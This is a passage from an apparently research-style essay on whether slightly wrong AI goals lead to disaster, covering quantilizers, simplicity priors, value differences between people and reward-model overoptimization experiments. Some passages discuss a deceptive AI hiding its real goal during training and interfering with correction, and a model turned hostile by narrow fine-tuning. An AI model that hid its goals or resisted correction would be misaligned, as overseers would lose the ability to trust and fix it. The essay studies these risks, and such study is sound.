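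Quantilizers also make the disagreement rate much more useful. A single wrong rating can lead a maximizer to disaster. But if g disagrees with f on at most a share β of the options, again measured by the base distribution, a quantilizer picks a misrated option with probability at most β/q. If β is 1% and q is 10%, it has at least a 90% chance of picking a correctly rated option, which will be among the best 11% by human values.

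In exchange, people can lose much of the value that a very capable agent could find. They would lose almost nothing if human value were spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the options, since the average option in the top thousandth would be worth 0.9995. But suppose one plan in a million would cure a disease and the rest wouldn't. A maximizer with the correct goal would find the cure every time, while the quantilizer would find it one time in a thousand, because the cap on probability limits rare good plans as much as rare bad ones.

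A quantilizer gives little protection when the goal is wrong about most options. If the goal is human values with the sign reversed, picking from its top thousandth of options means picking from the worst thousandth by human standards. The expected loss is still at most a thousand times that of an ordinary choice, but this bound is useless because it can exceed the worst possible loss.

The base distribution matters too. If the terrible options made up one thousandth of it instead of one millionth, a quantilizer with q at one thousandth would be certain to pick one. MIRI also says that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Repetition is dangerous because small risks accumulate. If an agent makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a 0.1% chance of hitting the spike, it has about a 63% chance of hitting it at least once.

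A quantilizer might also hand its task to a maximizer, although this is unlikely if such delegation is very rare in the base distribution. It also isn't clear how to build a quantilizer with modern methods. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, someone who helped write a proposal for risk-averse AI called training a quantilizer an open problem. *Explained simply quantilizers* points out that training on human feedback already includes a penalty for moving too far from a base policy, but such a penalty doesn't by itself cap how much more likely each option can become than under the base policy.

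### Correction over time

Cross and colleagues suggest that a quantilizer might be easier to redirect once people discover a mistake in its goal, whereas a maximizer might try to prevent the correction. If people can correct a near-miss goal, it does harm only until they do.

Grace thought this could make a large difference. She agreed that imperfect alignment would be a big problem if an AI suddenly took over the world, though not obviously one that would destroy all value. But if AI instead became a large part of the world's systems while people could still modify it and build new versions, she argued, the outcome would depend on how fast people corrected its values compared with how fast its influence grew. She noted that many individuals, companies and political processes already don't quite share broad human values, and that laws, social pressure and individual campaigns keep pulling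 them back toward those values.

In a rough model with invented numbers, AI systems make 1% of important decisions today, their goals have an error of 20% on some measure, and correction stops working once they make half of the decisions. If their share of decisions doubles every year and people halve the error every two years, an error of about 2.8% becomes permanent. If their share doubles every three months instead, the permanent error is about 12%. If it doubles every year but people halve the error every six months, the permanent error is less than 0.01%. In this model, the two speeds affect the final error only through their ratio. How much value that error destroys still depends on the measure of closeness and the form of f.

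Several replies to Grace's piece gave reasons why correction might fail. One reader argued that a deceptive AI, which hides its real goal during training, could be more than slightly misaligned, because training no longer pushes its real goal towards the intended one and the AI may interfere with attempts to correct it. The reader added that an AI with a merely imperfect goal could become deceptive after its release. If that happened, the measured error in the rough model would keep shrinking while the real error stayed the same or grew.

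Another reader thought that existing safeguards work largely because today's actors have limited or similar amounts of power. No government has eliminated dissent, for instance. These safeguards might not hold against an AI more powerful than most other actors combined, even if it gained that power slowly, because each step might seem worth taking. A third worried that the arrival of very capable AI could be the last good chance to get alignment right. People might improve on the present but then be stuck with any remaining errors.

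The belief that values could become fixed this century also appears elsewhere. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds MacAskill's case that this century's events could have effects as lasting as extinction surprisingly robust. It gives less support to the claim that anyone can predict whether a particular event would make the future better or worse. If both assessments are right, people might have only a short time to correct a near-miss goal and be unsure which changes would help.

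Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offered a more hopeful reply, which Turner later praised. If an AI understood and respected people's desire for autonomy and control, it would presumably ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could then correct its other mistakes even if its power grew very quickly. Respect for that desire is therefore one of the most important values for a near-miss goal to include. Without it, an AI could make even a small mistake permanent before anyone noticed.

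## Choosing a distribution over near-miss goals

Even if people agree on a closeness measure, a loss threshold and the agent's power, they need to know which mistakes are likely before they can say that almost all near misses are fatal. A toy world shows how much this matters, although it isn't a model of any real AI system.

### One mistake per thousand states

The toy world has N states. Humans rate the best one at 1 − h and nearly all the others at 0. The agent's goal copies the human ratings, except that a fraction b of the states, chosen at random, get new ratings, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

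Each new rating has a probability of 1 − h of staying below the best state's rating. There are bN new ratings, so the chance that a mistaken state comes out on top is about:

> 1 − (1 − h)^(bN)

The formula leaves out the small chance that the best state is misrated. Since nearly all states are worthless, the misrated state at the top of the ranking is almost certainly worthless, and a maximizer will bring it about. The table uses h = 0.1 and b = 0.1%.

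| Number of states, N | Mistaken ratings | Chance that a mistaken state comes out on top |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 65% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 99.997% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

The disagreement rate is the same in every row, so by that measure the goals are equally close to human values. But the claim that almost all near-miss goals lose nearly everything is false in the two smaller worlds and true in the two larger ones.

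This is a simple version of an argument called extremal Goodhart, named after Goodhart's law, which is roughly the claim that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. Carlsmith calls the argument the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. A slightly wrong goal may match human values well across the options people normally consider, but a powerful agent searches a much larger set, where the two no longer match. An option's top score on the wrong goal is then no evidence of its human value, so its expected value is about that of a random option, which in the toy world is almost nothing.

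Carlsmith adds that the argument needs to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down. In the toy world, it breaks down because the mistakes are large and unrelated. We can set N to a million, so that 1,000 worthless states have wrong ratings, and change only the form of the mistakes.

| Form of the 1,000 mistakes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Each state gets its own random rating from 0 to 1 | Practically 100% |
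| Errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 | 74% |
| All 1,000 states get the same random rating | 10% |
| Errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 | 0.3% |
| No error is larger than 0.05 | 0% |

In the bell-curve rows, ratings can go below 0 or above 1. A modest reduction in the typical size of the errors, from 0.3 to 0.2, cuts the chance of disaster from about three in four to about one in 300. The middle row matters because a learner may misjudge a whole class of situations in the same way, which gives the agent one chance to go badly wrong instead of a thousand.

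The result also depends on how many states are worthless. If 40% of all states were nearly as good as the best one, a random winner would be that good 40% of the time, so the almost-all reading would be false however many random mistakes the goal contained. It's reasonable to call nearly all states worthless if they include every possible arrangement of matter, but less so if they are only the plans an agent could carry out and might seriously consider.

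Treating all near-miss goals as equally likely does not avoid these choices, because the answer then depends on how closeness is measured. Suppose ratings have two decimal places, the world has a million states, and a near-miss goal may misrate up to 1,000 of them. Goals with exactly 1,000 errors then outnumber goals with 999 by about 100,000 to 1. A goal picked at random will almost certainly have as many errors as the rule allows, all unrelated, and an agent that maximizes it will almost certainly cause a disaster. If the rule instead allows any number of errors of up to 0.05 each, none of the near-miss goals causes a disaster. Also, no training process picks near-miss goals with equal probability.

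### Simplicity priors

A more realistic distribution would reflect how AI systems learn. Cross and colleagues cite evidence that machine-learning models tend to learn simple functions. They say a natural choice would therefore be a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to goals with shorter descriptions.

Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, explains how to build such a prior for situations. One chooses a language, generates random symbols until the symbol for "end" comes up, and ignores any string that doesn't describe exactly one situation. A situation's probability is then the chance that a random string describes it. To do the same for goals, one can toss a coin to write computer programs in zeros and ones, and see which goal each program outputs. A given ten-bit program has a probability of 1 in 1,024, and each extra bit halves it. A goal's probability is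 the sum of the probabilities of all the programs that output it.

However, the result depends on the programming language. Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language can make the probability of a given function arbitrarily large or small. According to *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, the same is true of the probability of catastrophe. If a closeness condition allows at least one catastrophic goal and one harmless goal, some simplicity prior makes catastrophe almost certain and another makes it almost impossible.

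The condition always admits a harmless goal, since f counts as close to itself. Theorem 5.1, the thin-spike result, provides a catastrophic one. As long as a program can output both goals, the construction goes like this:

1. Take any ordinary programming language and a catastrophic near-miss goal, c.
2. Define a new language in which every ordinary program needs ten zeros in front of it. When the computer reads ten zeros, it runs whatever follows as an ordinary program.
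3. If a 1 appears anywhere in the first ten bits, the computer stops there and outputs c.
4. Toss a coin to write programs in the new language, and keep only those that output a near-miss goal.

The chance of ten zeros in a row is 1 in 1,024. In all other cases the program outputs c, which is a near miss and so passes step 4. At least 99.9% of the probability therefore goes to a catastrophic goal. If the language required 20 zeros, the figure would be at least 99.9999%. If a harmless goal replaces c in step 3, the result reverses, and the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.1% with ten zeros and 0.0001% with 20.

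Both languages can express everything the ordinary one can, and all other programs become only ten bits longer. By a standard theorem, changing the language changes the length of the shortest description by at most a constant. This bound still allows large changes in probability, because adding ten bits to the length divides the probability by 1,024.

Tightening the closeness condition doesn't solve the problem unless it removes every catastrophic goal, because the construction works with whatever goals remain. So the claim that "almost all near misses are fatal under a simplicity prior" still depends on the language, as does the hopeful claim that a thin spike is too complicated to arise. Anyone who makes either claim needs to specify the language.

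### Can the learner or the data settle it?

A natural complaint is that the new language is rigged. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses a similar complaint about simplicity priors for predicting sequences. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. In what Neth calls a "gruesome" language, the second program is shorter, so after ten zeros the prior makes a one more probable than another zero. Neth argues that people need a principled reason to reject the gruesome language, even though it seems perverse. They can't simply say that Python is simpler, because what counts as simple depends on the language.

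For AI systems there may be such a reason, because the training process makes some functions easier to learn than others. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* suggests choosing a language whose bias matches that of a real learning algorithm. This seems the right approach, since it replaces an arbitrary choice with one researchers can base on measurement.

But the measurements would have to be precise. If researchers misjudged the length of one goal's description by ten bits, they would misjudge its odds against another goal by a factor of about a thousand. The general finding that learned functions tend to be simple is much too coarse to provide that precision. A preference for short descriptions may also be little help in predicting a goal that a system learns from an enormous dataset, because the goal might be nearly as complex as the data.

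Another reply is that the prior stops mattering once the learner has seen enough data. Suppose the odds start at 1,024 to 1 in favour of a catastrophic goal over a harmless one, and that each observation is twice as likely if the harmless goal is correct. After 10 observations the odds are even, and after 20 they favour the harmless goal by 1,024 to 1. Neth describes a theorem that supports the general idea. If two priors agree about which events have zero probability, their predictions almost surely converge as observations accumulate. All standard simplicity priors meet this condition.

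But the theorem is about the long run, and training always stops after a finite amount of data. For any amount of data, someone could define a language with enough extra zeros to outweigh that data.

Near misses pose a more serious problem. An observation can change the odds between two goals only if they differ on it, and a thin-spike goal is equal or very close to f almost everywhere. If the spike covers one millionth of the states, a million random training examples would miss it 37% of the time. If the spike lies in a kind of situation that never comes up in training, even unlimited training data won't reveal it. The convergence theorem doesn't help, because it concerns future observations from the same sequence, and an agent's most important choices may involve situations that the sequence never includes.

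Neth's main objection is that no computer can calculate these simplicity priors exactly, so a real system would have to use an approximation. But any prior that a computer can calculate gives zero probability to some sequence that a computer could generate. A computer can build such a sequence digit by digit, adding a 1 whenever the prior gives a 1 less than a 50% chance of coming next, and a 0 otherwise. The prior never gives the correct digit more than a 50% chance, so the probability it gives to the sequence shrinks to zero as digits are added.

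Two approximations can rule out different sequences in this way. They then disagree about which events have zero probability, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will converge. Neth cites a further result that they may even move towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence. One could force them to agree by ruling out some sequences in advance, but that requires substantive assumptions about the world. The same seems true of learned goals. Data helps a great deal when it covers the situations that matter, but somebody still has to justify an assumption about the situations it doesn't cover.

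### Where mistaken goals come from

Asking how an agent would come to have a slightly wrong goal may be more useful than looking for a neutral prior. The main possible answers lead to quite different expectations.

| Source of near-miss goals | Typical mistake | Likely share of disasters |
|---|---|---|
| A uniform draw from all near-miss goals | As many unrelated errors as the closeness measure allows | Anywhere from none to nearly all, depending on the closeness measure |
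| Slips in a hand-written goal | A whole value is missing | High if the missing values multiply the worth of the rest |
| Errors of a trained model | Many small errors, perhaps with large ones in unfamiliar situations | Disputed |
| Differences between people | Different weights, and some values that others lack | Low if most people would make tolerable rulers |

The almost-all reading is strongest for hand-written goals. In *But exactly how complex and fragile?*, Grace compares leaving consciousness out of a description of value with forgetting to say that faces have nostrils. People tend to leave out what they take for granted, which may include some of the most important things. In the example of ten goods on one budget, leaving out one good lost everything under the multiplicative rule, while halving its weight lost 2%.

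Definitions can go wrong too. One commenter on Grace's piece tried to imagine an AI whose goal was to fulfil human requests. The commenter found that "fulfil", "human" and "request" all needed definitions so complicated that he or she wouldn't have trusted them even after working on them for a very long time.

But developers now rely mainly on training. Grace guesses that writing down human values was closer to the plan when Yudkowsky published his essay in 2009, and that people remembered his conclusion without revising it for deep learning. If she is right, the classic examples come from a distribution that no longer matches how AI systems get their goals.

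### Grace's argument from faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, develops the comparison with faces. Machine-learning systems that generate human faces almost never leave out the nose, even though faces could be called "fragile" in the sense that one without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face at all. Grace shows eight generated faces that she says she didn't cherry-pick, and writes that almost none of the faces on the source website are blatantly abnormal. She did once see a face made of neon green goo, but she expects that developers could make such failures very rare.

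She thinks that if an AI learned her values as well as these systems have learned faces, it might carry them out better than she does. She also can't describe a disastrous goal that is very close to human values and that a well-trained system might plausibly have. She considers a slightly different concept of justice, or valuing satisfaction "a smidgen more" relative to joy, but neither sounds to her like it would end everything worthwhile.

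Grace also suggests that more training data should shrink the remaining gap between a trained goal and the intended one. If people also learn their values largely from examples, an AI's values might differ from a person's about as much as two people's values differ from each other. She makes a major exception for a deceptive AI, whose real goal could be almost anything.

This argument improves on the three minds in *Value is Fragile* in one respect, because it uses the output of a real process instead of hand-picked failures. But eight faces are a small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random, eight good results would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 31% at the 95% confidence level. Grace's impression of the rest of the website suggests a much lower rate, but only for faces.

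*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) answers Grace point by point. In a short reply on Twitter, Nate Soares questioned whether the faces were the right test. He said he would pay attention when the image a system rates most face-like looks human. A generator produces typical faces, but a maximizer selects whatever scores highest, which may be something very strange.

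A commenter on Grace's earlier piece had already suggested a test of this kind: find the image that a classifier scores as most cat-like, and see whether it looks like a cat to people. The commenter quoted research on image-recognition networks which found that optimizing an image to activate parts of a network tends to produce noise and meaningless patterns, a sort of optical illusion for the network. That counts against the optimistic guess, although the commenter wasn't sure how much it proved.

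Grace's defenders pointed out that a face generator doesn't work by maximizing a face score. The most probable face from one well-known generator looks normal. Her critics answered that an agent with goals scores possible futures by its goal and looks for the best one, rather than picking a typical one.

Both sides seem to be right about different systems. The faces would be fairly encouraging if an AI acted by imitating good outcomes it had seen, but they would be little evidence about the result if it searched hard for the highest score. A system can produce excellent typical faces without being able to score every possible image reliably. Experiments that optimize for learned scores are more relevant to that second case than the faces are.

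The commenter who suggested the cat test also distinguished between whether errors exist and how likely anyone is to encounter them. Researchers can construct images that a classifier labels very differently from how a person would, but such images may be unlikely to turn up unless someone deliberately looks for them. If so, the existential reading would be true of learned concepts even though the errors were too rare to matter. An agent that searches for the highest score may still find these errors, without trying to, if they score highest.

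Another objection is that an AI can know what people value without wanting it. An AI will probably understand human values by the time it is dangerous, but that doesn't determine its goal. Yudkowsky, whom Carlsmith quotes, expects training to do worse with goals than with facts. When a false belief leads to wrong predictions, reality "hits back", but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. If this objection is right, trained goals may not be near misses, and the share of near misses that are fatal would matter less.

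Examples of human behaviour also leave some questions open. A commenter on Grace's earlier piece asked what an AI trained on such examples would conclude about whether it is good to create extra happy people. Someone has to decide which behaviour to treat as a mistake and which as evidence of what people value, and many people might regard the resulting answer as catastrophic. This kind of error would be systematic, so more data of the same kind wouldn't remove it, and retraining the system might well reproduce it.

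### Other people as near misses

Human values vary, which gives us a set of near misses we already know something about. If f is one person's values, other people's values are presumably close to it by most measures. If f is some combination of everybody's values, each individual's values are a near miss.

Carlsmith points out in *An even deeper atheism* that the universal reading implies disaster from other people's values as well as from an AI's. The extremal Goodhart argument implies the same, unless something else intervenes, because it allows any difference in values, however small, to cause disaster. Someone who rejects that conclusion has to explain what protects people from one another's values and whether the same thing could protect them from an AI's.

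Carlsmith considers the assumption of agreement after long reflection undefended. He also discusses the possibility that people's selfish desires would level off once they had plenty of resources, so that their more generous values would guide their choices. He asks why an AI's desires couldn't level off too in that case. Soares expects the first AI minds to be messy collections of mechanisms whose final goals depend on the details of how they resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith replies that this sounds a lot like a description of people.

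He does take seriously the possibility that human values would diverge. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says moral systems mostly agree about familiar cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, because people developed all of them to fit those cases. They are like train lines that share a route through the city and then end in different towns. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who care about preventing suffering, may be very similar people who give similar everyday advice. But at the extreme, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* quotes the same passage, so differences between people can also be part of an argument for worrying about AI.

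The negative utilitarian is a good candidate for a human near miss that would lose everything, so the existential reading is plausible even among people. The almost-all reading is much harder to believe. Carlsmith thinks "tons of humans" would produce futures far better than one full of paperclips. Turner makes a similar point in an essay on his website, TurnTrout, although he later called the essay's presentation somewhat confused. He writes that his brother cares about him in an imperfect, human way. A future with his brother as a superintelligent dictator would, he argues, still contain a lot of value for Turner, even if it might be quite bad for other reasons. He concludes that an argument that every imperfect copy of our values leads to ruin "seems to prove too much".

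These are only intuitions, since nobody has seen a person optimize a universe. In the discussion of Grace's earlier piece, Shah was more cautious. He told Wentworth that their values presumably differed, but that making Wentworth more capable wouldn't obviously lead to doom for Shah and wouldn't obviously avoid it either.

Grace argues that if human values cover a region instead of a single point, rule by an AI whose values fall inside that region should be no worse, on average, than rule by some other person. She admits that rule by such an AI could still be a huge loss for someone whose ideal future is vastly better than anyone else's, especially if they would otherwise have controlled a small part of the future. But that person would have reason to worry about other people as well as AI.

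A commenter on *An even deeper atheism* extended this reasoning to agents who share power. If adding powerful agents with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too. But the commenter doubted that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion, even with a larger share of the power. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that different values are dangerous in themselves. It is weaker against the fear of a single maximizer, because population growth doesn't give any one person control of everything.

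Carlsmith suggests that if small differences between people turn out to be survivable, this may be a clue about how much small differences matter with AI. The strength of that clue depends on whether AI mistakes resemble human differences in kind as well as size. People have similar bodies and genes, have much of their upbringing in common, and nearly all value friendship and dislike pain. A trained system could match a typical person on every ordinary question and still have a kind of error no human has ever had.

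## Estimating the share of bad near misses from experiments

Nobody can sample the goals of a future superintelligence. Researchers can, however, pick a goal they know, train many systems to learn it imperfectly, and see what happens when something optimizes for the results. An experiment like this bears on the almost-all reading if the experimenters do the following:

1. They know the true goal and can score every outcome by it.
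2. They draw many near-miss goals from a process that resembles real training, instead of building goals to fail.
3. They optimize hard for each goal and report how hard.
4. They optimize equally hard for the true goal, as a control.
5. They report how the losses are spread across the goals, as well as the average loss.

The control matters because a poor result can have causes other than a bad goal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) studies reward models, neural networks that score another system's outputs. In its experiments, a more accurate reward model could produce worse results within a fixed training budget if it gave similar scores to most of the outputs the system tended to produce. Even the correct reward could produce worse results than a less accurate reward model for this reason.

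The spread matters because an average loss of 20% could mean that every goal loses 20% or that one goal in five loses everything. No published experiment seems to meet all five conditions, but several meet some of them.

### Learning a goal from imperfect people

An AI system can infer what people want by watching what they do, but it needs a model of how people act on their goals, and that model will be somewhat wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how much these errors distort the inferred reward in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the model's error by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much one probability distribution differs from another.

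The first result is an existence theorem. In any world with continuous actions, for any set of observed actions and any limit on the model's error, there is a possible person for whom the model's error stays within that limit but whose reward the system gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible between any two rewards.

The proof resembles the thin spike in that the imagined person behaves as the model predicts except in tiny regions around the actions the system observed. In one example, actions and the reward parameter both lie between 0 and 1, and the system observes a single action. The person gives a billion times the usual weight to actions extremely close to that one, but only if their reward parameter is below 0.001. The action is therefore strong evidence of a very low parameter, but a system whose model omits this quirk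 could infer a high one.

Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, and their second theorem excludes people like this. It assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to rewards. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to choose vanilla. Under this assumption:

> expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

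Here c measures how strongly the assumption holds. If c is 1, a model error of 0.01 limits the reward error to at most 0.02. If c is 0.001, the limit for the same model error is 20, which may be no protection at all. A better model of people always tightens the guarantee, but it may still be loose. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

They then tested less contrived errors. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping or cared too much about the near future. In the game Lunar Lander, some simulated pilots misjudged their engines and others were still learning to fly. Ten real people also played a version of the game and tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. In every case, a small error in the human model produced a small error in the inferred reward.

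This is encouraging evidence about how close a learned goal can get, but it doesn't show what share of close goals are disastrous. The simulations covered a few kinds of bias at different strengths, and the researchers combined the ten players' data into one average player. The unknown part of the reward was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The researchers didn't measure how much value an agent would lose by optimizing the inferred reward, because some environments can magnify even a tiny difference between the inferred and true rewards.

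*Human irrationality* (2021) is less reassuring. In its experiments, assuming the wrong kind of human model damaged the inferences far more than differences between the biases did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one further away. A system that assumes the person considered both will infer that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one. Serious mistakes therefore don't require contrived human behaviour. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' result, because ignoring short-sightedness altogether can be a large error in the human model.

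### A proxy trained on fifty points

An informal simulation, which two people wrote at a workshop and described in an online discussion, did include optimization. It worked like this:

1. Train a small neural network on random data and treat its output as the true utility. It takes ten numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a utility between 0 and 1.
2. Train a second network, the proxy, on the true utility of just 50 random points.
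3. Choose a million random points and adjust each in 50 small steps guided by the proxy.
4. Compare the adjusted points with random points that have the same proxy score.

The pair repeated this ten times and averaged the results. Points adjusted to raise the proxy score had fairly consistently lower true utility than random points with the same score, so searching for a high score had made the score a worse guide to true utility.

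They then trained the proxy to match the slope of the true utility at the sampled points instead of its value. This reversed the result, and the adjusted points now had higher true utility than random points with the same score. Because this small change in the training method turned a harmful bias into a helpful one, the description "a proxy learned from 50 points" is not enough to specify a distribution over near-miss goals.

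The comparison also doesn't measure how much value was lost. Suppose random points with a proxy score of 0.9 average 0.8 in true utility, and adjusted points with that score average 0.7. The proxy is misleading, but the adjusted points could still be much better than a typical point. Averaging over ten runs hides whether any single proxy did terribly. And the experiment tested only mild optimization, 50 small steps, in a world whose "values" came from random data.

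### Reward models under pressure

Developers often train language models with reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when a system optimizes too hard for such a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons that the gold model labelled.

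They optimized for each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The other was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, they fitted this formula:

> gain in gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized system and the original one, and α and β are constants for each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that value. The divergence is about 2.5 for best of 32 and about 10 for best of 60,000, the largest search they tried. This fourfold increase in divergence doubles d, so if a proxy's gold score peaked at best of 32, best of 60,000 would do no better than an answer chosen at random.

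The formula can't hold for unlimited optimization over a fixed set of answers. It implies that every proxy with a positive β would eventually do unlimited damage, but the result can't be worse than the worst answer in the set. Gao and colleagues also advise caution about extrapolating, particularly to systems capable enough to manipulate the proxy.

Within the range Gao and colleagues tested, larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores and less decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. So the damage depended on how well the proxy learned, as the hopeful side of the fragility debate would expect. But they chose the sizes and amounts of data to reveal a trend, so their proxies aren't a random sample from any training process.

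Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested best-of-n searches on 128 prompts, with n up to 8,192. The highest gold score each proxy achieved rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

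But Aouad and colleagues found each peak by checking the gold score at every search size. Their results show how much an imperfect proxy can achieve if someone stops the optimization at the right time. An agent that pursues the same proxy without limit won't stop at the peak, and we can't infer from the peak how much value would remain afterward.

Stopping early may not help either, depending on which outputs the proxy misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an exact toy model with two proxies that are equally close to the true goal when measured by their largest error, since each overrates some output by as much as 0.9. The true reward starts at 0.31. The first proxy overrates bad outputs that the system rarely produces, so optimization raises the true reward to about 0.67 before it falls to 0.40. The second proxy makes its largest error on an output that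 is already common, and the true reward falls from the start. Under one limited form of optimization, it drops to 0.04 while the proxy reward reaches 0.87.

### Counting bad reward models

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this share. They tested 13 learned reward models on five public tasks. For each prompt they had 32 answers and knew which were correct, so they didn't need a gold model. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they checked whether the reward model's top-ranked eighth of answers were correct less often than the average answer.

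| Tasks included | Combinations | Top answers worse than average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 65 | 6 | 9% |
| Coding only | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| The other four | 52 | 0 | 0% |

Nearly half of the reward models failed this test on coding, and none failed it on the other four tasks. The overall figure of 9% therefore depends on giving the five tasks equal weight. It would be higher if coding counted for more, and it would be zero if coding were excluded. The 65 combinations of model and task also reuse the same 13 models, so they provide less information than 65 independent samples would.

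Failing this test is much less serious than losing almost everything. In the worst case, choosing the best of 32 answers instead of a random one lowered the rate of correct programs by 17 percentage points. That would be a near-total loss only if fewer than about one program in five had been correct to begin with. For three other models, the drops were about 17, 8 and 6 points, with the 6-point drop measured from a peak at best of two. At this level of optimization, the results clearly count against the claim that almost all learned reward models lead to disaster on these tasks.

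Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used stronger optimization in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained 27 reward models, one for each combination of three language model families, three amounts of data and three random seeds. They measured how much of each gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. When they chose the best of 64 answers, this unsupported share averaged 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

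The same researchers also trained 12 language models with reinforcement learning. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score was unsupported by the gold score. But the gold score levelled off above its starting point, so by that measure none of the 12 models lost nearly everything.

But the 12 models learned from only two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, so they provide little evidence about the share of reward models that are bad. Wang and colleagues had matched the two for accuracy, at 79.8% on comparisons not used in training, but the language models trained with them developed opposite faults. The table shows how these language models answered ordinary factual questions and how often they made up details about things that don't exist.

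| Language model | Reward model | Correct answers | No answer | Made-up details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on which goal is treated as the true one. This model's gold score improved during training, and it made up far fewer details. But the share of factual questions it answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%, so a person who wanted only correct answers to such questions would have lost 94% of the value. The gold score is the output of trained models, and it can miss things that people care about.

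The optimization was also limited, because the language models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters and the training penalized them for moving too far from their original behaviour. Wang and colleagues think this penalty explains why the gold score levelled off. In one exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell further from its peak, but still by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

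Two reward models can represent a whole training process only if they are typical of it, and there is some reason to doubt that any small sample is. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same data gave quite different scores to identical answers, with an average variance above 4 on each of four test sets. We can't tell from this disagreement how many of the ten would lead to bad results. All ten were also built on the same language model, so they may share errors that wouldn't show up as disagreement.

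### Two memorable failures

In 2019, OpenAI researchers reported that a coding mistake had reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a language model on human preferences. The mistake also reversed the penalty that kept the text natural, so the model still wrote fluently while training pushed it towards the text people rated worst. The researchers had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon produced almost nothing else.

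This bug is a real case of the minus-sign edit, so it supports the existential reading if we measure closeness by the length of the edit. It doesn't support any particular estimate of the share of near misses that are bad, because the researchers described this bug for its unusual result, and nobody counted the bugs that did little harm. The damage was also limited to bad text from a model they could retrain.

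Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples included a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a class. Later experiments reproduced the effect in smaller models and with other narrow kinds of bad data, including bad medical advice.

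The change to the training data was small, but the change in the model's goals, if it has stable goals, may have been large. If it was large, the model is evidence that a small mistake in training can produce a distant goal, which is a separate concern from near misses. The 20% figure is also a share of one model's answers to selected questions, not of near-miss goals. The experiment tested conversation rather than hard optimization, so it doesn't show what a powerful agent with the same goals would do.

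### From a few thousand answers to a capable agent

With best-of-n, we can calculate what these experiments could have missed. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to one millionth of the possible answers, all of them terrible. The chance that best-of-n returns one of them is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this limit.

| Search | Answers per prompt | Chance of a terrible answer |
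|---|---|---|
| Largest in Gui and colleagues' test of 13 reward models | 32 | 0.003% |
| Largest in Wang and colleagues | 256 | 0.03% |
| Largest in Aouad and colleagues | 8,192 | 0.8% |
| Largest in Gao and colleagues | 60,000 | 6% |
| Hypothetical | 1 million | 63% |
| Hypothetical | 10 million | 99.995% |

Every reward model in these experiments could have a flaw of this size, and in most of them the average scores would barely show it. Good results at best of 32 are therefore weak evidence about an agent that searches far more thoroughly, although the calculation doesn't show that such flaws are likely.

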